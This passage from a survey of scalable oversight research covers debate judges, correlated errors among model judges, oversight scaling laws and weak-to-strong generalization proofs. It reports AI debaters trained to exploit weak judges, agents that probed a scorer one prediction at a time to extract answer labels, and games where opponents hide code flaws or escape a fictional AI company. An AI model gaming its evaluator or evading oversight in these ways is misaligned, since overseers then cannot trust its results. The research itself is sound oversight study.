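| Procedure | Accuracy |
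|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two consultants arguing separately | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Better of the two strong models, without a judge | 64.6% |

Debate did about as well as picking one of the two answers at random. Disagreement resolution did much better, but the judge contributed very little. The strong models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and one of the judges, GPT-4o-mini, then adopted their answer at least 99.5% of the time. So the experiment mostly measured whether two strong models reach the correct answer by talking to each other. Always deferring to the better model would have given slightly more correct answers, but a judge would need some track record for the two models to know which was better.

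Agreement between models can also deprive a judge of useful evidence, because it leaves no dissenting answer to consider. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, an especially difficult test, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 often talked each other into the wrong answer. Judges were right in about 38% of these cases, compared with 57% when they read the two models' separate arguments.

Jiang and colleagues found that, for this pair of models, disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges but lost to it by about 3 points with stronger ones. The method may suit very large gaps in ability between judge and models, but the researchers assumed that the strong models were honest and selected questions on which one of them already had the right answer. A judge that adopts almost every consensus the models reach has no protection if both are mistaken or have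 the same reason to mislead it.

### Judges that start with a false belief

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* measured what judges believed before they read any arguments. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about little-known scientific and technological developments. The human judges were not experts, so they lacked information and skill. About half also began with a false general belief that favoured the false statement. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will probably also think that US policy on them in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research, when it restricted an existing market.

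Each judge chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single consultant, and chose again. The full study had 507 human participants in five conditions. The main result comes from the condition in which individual judges read a debate and answered the same question again:

| Judge | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
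| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

People's improvement under debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028), while the change under consultancy was not. However, the debate group started 10 points below the consultancy group and below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its gain may be a return towards 50%. The two groups finished only about 9 points apart. The result is encouraging but needs a larger replication.

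Among the model judges in the table, the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were significant, while the loss for Claude Sonnet 4 fell just short of significance. The relevant facts were probably in these models' training data, which would explain why they started so high and had little to gain. Claude Sonnet 4 may also have been too close in ability to the debaters and Gemma too far below them, but the researchers treat this explanation as tentative because they didn't vary the ability gap directly.

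They also instructed model judges to hold the true or the false general belief. With a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13% of the time before the debate and 8% afterwards, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4% to 20%. It's hard to know how much we can learn about belief from these results, because the prompt told the judge to answer from an assigned point of view but to revise it for good reasons. A model might keep the wrong answer only to follow the first instruction.

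Asking several judges helped people more than models. When groups of people voted after a debate, with confident members' votes counting for more, they were right 65% of the time, up from 46%. Discussion among the judges added nothing beyond what the debate had achieved. In panels of seven copies of one model, discussion changed accuracy from 51% to 48%, whereas in panels of different models it raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. In panels of three copies, an outnumbered judge gave up the right answer 26% of the time but switched from a wrong answer to the right one only 18% of the time. The panels of different models also had varied personas, so it is unclear whether the models or the personas made the difference.

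Each judge in this experiment started with a wrong belief, but the true statement was always one of its two options. An evaluator whose hypotheses are all false is worse off. The tasks also required little reasoning, so they can't show whether debate would correct people's mistakes about something that takes a long argument to explain.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

A judge without an answer key often compares the model's answer with its own. If both make the same mistake, the judge will mark a wrong answer as right. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models share mistakes and whether this affects their judgements.

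Two accurate models agree often even if their errors are unrelated. If each is right 90% of the time, they are both right or both wrong on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions by chance. An older measure of similarity therefore counts only the excess,

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the models agree in this sense on 91% of questions, their similarity is 0.09/0.18 = 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined the measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probability each model gives to every option.

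They then had nine models judge other models' written answers to thousands of difficult questions. Judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to the judge's own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation reflects accuracy, because models that are often right also tend to agree. But after the researchers controlled for accuracy, every judge still showed a correlation between 0.35 and 0.65. In one case, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

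A more capable judge may still lack the right hypothesis about the answer. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. If this trend continues, a second model judge will catch a smaller and smaller share of the errors the first one misses. The evidence is correlational, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without also changing its ability. Since the questions all had known answers, the study can't reveal misconceptions that the models share with the people who wrote the answer key.

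A judge may make the opposite error and treat good but unfamiliar work as a mistake, as the club player might with a sound queen sacrifice. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) offers a little evidence on this. In the experiment, AI supervisors watched recordings of AI workers handling refunds, recalls and stock in a simulated online shop. Before each irreversible action, the supervisor could let the worker proceed or replace the action with another, but it could intervene only once and didn't know how the run would end. The researchers then let the same worker continue from that point and compared the result with that of replaying the original action.

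Supervisors intervened in 16 of 90 cases (18%) when the most successful worker, Qwen 3.8 Flash, was on course to succeed, and in 5 of 59 cases (8%) when a weaker worker was. Each case is one supervisor watching one successful run. Three of the five supervisors were models that had done worse than Qwen as workers. These three intervened in 11 of their 54 cases with Qwen (20%) and 3 of their 39 cases with weaker workers (8%).

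This is weak evidence that better work looks more suspicious. One supervisor, GPT-6 Luna, raised seven of the 16 false alarms. The runs came from different tasks, without a matched set of successes and failures for each worker. The three weaker supervisors were also the same models as the three weaker workers, so they may have let those workers proceed because the behaviour resembled their own. The false alarms did little damage, because the workers usually finished the task anyway.

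The supervisors didn't know the outcome of the runs, and this mattered for one of them. When Canale and Soulis told GPT-6.1 Sol that a run had failed and showed it the whole record, its single correction raised the worker's success rate by 45 points. When it watched the same runs live, the gain was 31 points. An evaluator may therefore be better at explaining failures afterwards than at preventing them. A program could check the result of every task, and the workers weren't trying to deceive anyone, so the experiment can't show how supervisors would do against a far more capable worker that was trying to deceive them.

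### Wider gaps

Most of these studies compare a few fixed pairs of judge and model. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) instead estimated how a judge's success changes as the gap in ability grows. They had many models of different ability play four games, each between an overseer and an opponent. In the first, the opponent hides a flaw in a computer program and the overseer inspects the code. In the second, the opponent tries to escape from a fictional AI company. The third is the party game Mafia, in which players try to identify a secret killer. In the fourth, the overseer judges a debate.

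The researchers gave each model a rating for every game and role, using the Elo system from chess. An overseer with rating G beats an opponent with rating H with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance of winning, and an opponent rated 400 points higher wins ten times out of eleven. Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's preferences, and fitted lines to the results.

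The benefit of greater ability differed a lot between games. Stronger models were better at judging debates but no better at misleading a judge. This is encouraging for debate, although on one of the four sets of questions judges hardly improved either. In the game with hidden flaws, the opponent gained more from ability than the overseer did, because stronger models more often produced a flaw that worked. Among the flaws that worked, those from stronger models were no harder to detect.

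Engels and colleagues used the lines to calculate how often oversight would succeed if the opponent's general rating were 400 points above the overseer's. They allowed the overseer to work in stages, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every stage has to succeed, so three stages that each work 80% of the time all succeed only 51% of the time. With the best number of stages, the success rates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for hidden flaws and 9.4% for the escape game. Debate's rate is barely above the 50% that a judge would get by picking a side at random, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. The rates generally fall as the gap widens, although debate levels off near 50%.

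In these games the overseer mainly lacked skill, and in the debates it also couldn't see the source text. The researchers calculated the figures by extending fitted lines, assuming that neither side's ability levels off. Engels and colleagues also caution that they used prompts to make the opponents deceptive. An evaluator who relies on the lines for a much stronger model repeats the grader's inference from easy questions to hard ones. If the stronger model found a way to mislead the judge that none of the tested models could find, the data wouldn't reflect it.

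Training could teach a model to exploit a judge even without a large increase in general ability. The experiments in this section did not train models to win over a particular judge. If a judge has systematic errors, a model rewarded for its approval gets thousands of chances to find them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports that recent attempts to train debaters with a weaker judge improved the debaters' accuracy in mathematics but also taught them to exploit the judge. Other work found less exploitation with debate than with a standard training method. A judge's accuracy before the model is trained is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy against a model trained on its verdicts.

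## Training a stronger model on a weaker supervisor's labels

A weak supervisor, either a person or a model, can label examples and use them to train a stronger model, called the student. If the trained student's answers differ from some of the labels, the supervisor has to decide whether the labels or the answers are wrong.

The rate of disagreement alone doesn't show whether the student is more accurate than its supervisor. Suppose every question has two possible answers, the supervisor is right 70% of the time, and the student disagrees with it on 15% of questions. Exactly one of them is right in each disagreement, so the student's accuracy could be anywhere from 55% to 85%.

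### The original experiments

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small model as the supervisor. Their models, from the GPT-4 family, had already learned from large amounts of text, a stage called pretraining. For each task, the researchers did the following:

1. Train a small model on correct labels, then have it label new examples.
2. Train a larger model, the student, on the small model's labels.
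3. Train another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to find out how well it can do.

They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

(student − supervisor) / (copy trained on correct labels − supervisor).

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the other copy 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the other copy. A student that imitated its supervisor exactly would recover none of it.

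Students almost always outperformed their supervisors, which Burns and colleagues called weak-to-strong generalization. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when it learned from a GPT-2-level model. The researchers then changed the training to reinforce the student's confidence in its own answers, even when those answers contradicted the labels. For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%. On chess puzzles, students could recover more than 40% of the gap when the two models were close in size, but almost none of it with the smallest supervisors.

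The results were much worse for reward modelling, where students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. In this task, a model learns to predict which of two chatbot responses people prefer. Developers use these predictions to train chatbots, so this task is the closest of the three to supervising a real AI system.

Burns and colleagues also warned that their experiments might be too easy. A future model may be very good at predicting what people would say, so it could copy a human supervisor's mistakes more easily than their students could copy a small model's. The students' pretraining data also included plenty of human-level work, while a superhuman model may have no examples of superhuman work to learn from.

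Newer methods can recover much more. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. On a task about chat preferences, two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The AI agents recovered 97% in five days. One of the agents' methods, which recovered 78%, treats each weak label as uncertain evidence. It estimates how often the supervisor errs on similar examples, then combines the label with the strong model's own prediction before training.

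According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method also recovered 94% of the gap on a mathematics task and 47% on a coding task. But when the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, they found no significant improvement.

The 97% also overstates what a supervisor could achieve without an answer key. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked to a program that scored them against the correct labels, so their search for a good method relied on those labels. Some agents changed one prediction at a time to find out which answer was correct.

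### When disagreement measures improvement

In *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) proved that, for questions with numerical answers and under some conditions, a student's error is lower than its supervisor's by at least the misfit between them. Let g(x) be the correct answer to question x, w(x) the supervisor's label and s(x) the student's answer. A model's error is the average squared difference between its answers and the correct ones. The misfit is the average squared difference between the student's answers and the supervisor's labels.

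The student can learn only functions in a certain class, and it learns the one closest to the supervisor's labels. The theorem assumes that the class contains g, so the case is realizable for the student. It also assumes that the class is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. Then

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit.

To prove this, write ‖a‖² for the average of a(x)² and ⟨a, b⟩ for the average of a(x)b(x). The supervisor's error is

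‖w − g‖² = ‖w − s‖² + ‖s − g‖² + 2⟨w − s, s − g⟩.

On the right, ‖w − s‖² is the misfit and ‖s − g‖² is the student's error, so we only have to show that ⟨w − s, s − g⟩ is not negative. Move the student a small fraction t of the way from s towards g. The new function is still in the class, because the class is convex and contains both s and g. But s is already the closest member to w, so the move can't bring the student closer:

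‖w − s‖² ≤ ‖w − s − t(g − s)‖² = ‖w − s‖² + 2t⟨w − s, s − g⟩ + t²‖s − g‖².

We subtract ‖w − s‖² from both sides, divide by t and let t shrink to zero. This leaves 2⟨w − s, s − g⟩ ≥ 0, which completes the proof.

Suppose there are only two questions, so any pair of answers is a point in the plane. The student's class is the horizontal axis, so it always answers 0 to the second question. The supervisor's labels are (2, 3). The student learns (2, 0), the closest point on the axis. The misfit is 9 if we sum the squared differences instead of averaging them. The table shows what this means for three possible truths.

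| Truth | Supervisor's error | Student's error | Misfit | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 10 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| (2, 1) | 4 | 1 | 9 | 3 |
| (2, 2) | 1 | 4 | 9 | −3 |

The supervisor sees the same labels, student and misfit in every row. If the truth is (1, 0), which is in the student's class, the student improves by the full misfit. If it is (2, 1), the student still improves, but by less. If it is (2, 2), the student's error is four times the supervisor's. Unless the student's class contains the truth, then, the supervisor can't count on disagreement to mean that the student has improved. The truth no longer has to be in the supervisor's own hypothesis class, but the supervisor may know even less about what the student can represent.

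The theorem does allow a partial check, because if its assumptions hold, the supervisor's error can't be smaller than the misfit. So if the supervisor checks some of its labels and finds an error of only about 1, it can conclude that the student's class doesn't contain the truth. Passing this check proves little, because if the truth were (5, 2), the supervisor's error would be 10, which is larger than the misfit, but the student's error would be 13.

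In Charikar and colleagues' experiments on molecular properties, students improved by about as much as the misfit. In simulations, the researchers swapped the roles so that the model with the better internal description of the data supervised the worse one, and the misfit then matched the accuracy the student lost. The same happened when a larger student had too little pretraining data and ended up with a worse description than its smaller supervisor, so size alone doesn't show which model is stronger.

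### Other losses and wider classes

For the many tasks that require a choice between categories, researchers usually measure error by log loss. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) proves a similar theorem for log loss and many other measures. For log loss, the misfit is the KL divergence from the student's probabilities to the supervisor's. The student has to minimise this divergence, whereas ordinary training minimises the divergence in the opposite direction.

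The classes of functions that classifiers learn are usually not convex, so Mulgund and Pabbaraju train a weighted average of k classifiers instead. The theorem then holds with an extra term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√k.

They tested this with k = 100 on four language datasets and two image datasets. Every student had a lower log loss than its supervisor on the language datasets, and larger students had a larger misfit and a lower loss. But the misfit was consistently larger than the improvement. Realizability had failed, because even students trained on correct labels had a substantial loss. When the researchers measured errors against the predictions of the best student trained on correct labels, instead of against the truth, the improvement matched the misfit much more closely. A supervisor that uses the misfit to estimate the improvement will therefore tend to overestimate it.

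Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, drop both convexity and realizability. They average over the different supervisors and students that training could have produced, and add a correction to the bound. For squared error, the correction is

2 × (student's typical error) × (student's typical distance from the average supervisor),

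where "typical" means the square root of the average square, and the average covers the supervisors that could have produced that student. In the plane example with truth (2, 2), and only one possible supervisor, the correction is 2 × 2 × 3 = 12. The bound on the student's error is then 1 − 9 + 12 = 4, which is exactly right.

The correction disappears if the student matches the average supervisor. Suppose supervisors trained on different data label a question 2 or 4 equally often, and the student always answers 3. If the truth is 5, the supervisors' average squared error is 5, the misfit is 1 and the student's squared error is 4. Whatever the truth is, the student's error is lower than the supervisors' average by the misfit. But the student has removed only the errors that vary between supervisors, and its answer is still too low because both labels were too low.

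### When students copy their supervisors' errors

Burns and colleagues note that a student that simply fits the labels should learn to copy them perfectly, given unlimited examples and training. So if the student does better than its supervisor, something must have kept it from learning all the supervisor's errors.

One possibility is that training stopped early enough. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that stopping at the best moment raised the share of the gap recovered by 15 percentage points compared with training to the end, but they needed correct labels to identify that moment. They also found that larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones, although they have more capacity to copy.

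*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) analyses early stopping in a simple network with one trained layer. The supervisor's only weakness is that its network is too narrow, while the student's is infinitely wide. The student starts with the error of a model that has learned nothing and, if training never stops, ends with the supervisor's error. Stopping earlier can give it a lower error than the supervisor's, because it learns the main pattern before it learns the supervisor's mistakes.

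The student's error can't fall below the square of the supervisor's. A supervisor with an error of 0.1 can at best produce a student with an error of 0.01, and a student can't learn anything from a supervisor that has learned nothing. The student may not get close to this limit if the task combines simple and complex patterns, because each may require training to stop at a different time. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds, for linear regression, that a student can filter out its supervisor's random errors but can't overcome gaps in what the supervisor can represent.

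A shortage of labels can have the same effect as stopping early. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a student that has the same abilities as its supervisor and trains until it fits every label. It outperforms the supervisor only if the number of labels is in an intermediate range. With too few labels it learns too little, and with too many it also learns the supervisor's noise. In a version with a wider student, extra labels do no harm if the student's width limits how much it can copy. Labeling more examples may therefore make the student better or worse, depending on which limit applies.

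Pretraining may also protect the student. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) models a student whose pretraining has already narrowed the relevant feature of the data to a small range of possibilities, so the weak labels are needed only to pick it out. The number of examples required depends on the size of that range, not on the full complexity of the data. Awano and Suzuki also prove that the student retains what it learned about other tasks, whereas ordinary training can erase features similar to the new one. But their comparison also changes which examples the student trains on, so the weak labels may not be the reason for this difference.

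These explanations suggest that a student is most likely to inherit errors that are regular and easy to learn. Burns and colleagues' initial tests with artificial errors support this, since students improved more when the errors were harder to imitate. A student is therefore less likely to inherit a supervisor's occasional slips than a wrong rule the supervisor applies consistently.

### The most accurate supervisor may not be the best

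If a student filters out some of its supervisor's errors and copies others, the supervisor's accuracy is a poor guide to the student's. In the plane example with truth (1, 0), the supervisor with labels (2, 3) has an error of 10 and its student has an error of 1. A second supervisor with labels (4, 0) is slightly more accurate, with an error of 9. But its labels lie on the axis, so its student copies them exactly and also has an error of 9.

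Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work this out for squared error and students that learn in a linear way. When the student learns the closest function in its class, as in the plane example, its improvement is exactly

(the part of the supervisor's error that the student can't represent) − (the student's error if it had perfect labels).

For the supervisor with labels (2, 3) and the truth (2, 2), this is 1 − 4 = −3, as in the table.

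Li and Cai also prove that unlabelled data isn't enough to choose between supervisors. They describe two possible truths under which each of two supervisors gives the same labels and produces the same student. Under one truth, the first supervisor's student is worse than the supervisor by 1, and under the other it is better by 3. The results are reversed for the second supervisor. Without any correct labels, no method can determine which truth holds, however many unlabelled examples it has. A few correct labels can be enough to choose between the supervisors, and the number needed doesn't grow with the complexity of the student.

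For yes-or-no questions, the supervisor can focus on checking the disagreements. In the example at the start of this section, suppose it checks a random sample of them and finds that the student was right in 70%. The student's accuracy is then about 76%, which is 0.15 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 6 percentage points higher than the supervisor's.

Charikar and colleagues instead suggest subtracting each student's misfit from its supervisor's error and picking the student with the lowest result. On one dataset of molecules, this selected the best of eight students, but that student's error was 1.07, above the calculated upper bound of about 0.90. The method also requires correct labels to measure the supervisors' errors.

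*Trust Functions* (2026) selects individual labels instead. A program is trained on a small set of correct labels to predict when the weak model is right, based on that model's internal activity. The student then learns only from the labels the program predicts are right. On multiple-choice questions, mathematics and chess puzzles, students trained this way did nearly as well as students trained on correct labels. The grader, who can check only easy questions, would still have to assume that the same signs of reliability apply to hard ones.

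### Weak critics instead of weak labellers

A supervisor who can't label an answer may still notice that it ignores a condition or skips a case. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore had a weak model criticise a strong model's answers, which the strong model then revised. This raised the strong model's first-try accuracy from 50.5% to 52.0% on difficult science questions, and from 61.6% to 72.1% on a test of following instructions. In competition mathematics it rose from 71.7% to 75.0%, or two more problems out of 60.

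The gains were larger when the strong model had 16 tries and the researchers counted a question as solved if any of the answers was right. On the science questions, critiques raised the share solved from 83.8% to 90.4%. But someone who can't recognise the right answer gets little benefit from having it among 16 candidates.

It is also unclear how much the critiques contributed, because no condition had the strong model revise without one. In Kumar and colleagues' experiment, small models improved when told to revise without a report. Jin and colleagues tested bad critiques, chosen where possible because they had turned a right answer into a wrong one. With these critiques, the score for 16 tries on the science questions was 83.3%, slightly lower than without critiques. On the instruction-following test, it was 88.0%, compared with 77.8% without critiques and 90.8% with ordinary ones. So most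 of the gain on that test may have come from the chance to revise.

Jin and colleagues then used the critiques for training:

1. The strong model answers a question, the weak model criticises the answer, and the strong model revises it.
2. A filter keeps the critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique is relevant and useful.
3. Training teaches the strong model to respond without the critique as it would have done with it.
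4. The process repeats with the improved model's new answers.

The strong model improved over successive rounds. Although the weak critic doesn't need the right answer, the method as tested still requires an answer key for its filter. The grader could use the method on easy questions, but on hard ones it would have no way to distinguish critiques that corrected the solver from critiques that misled it.
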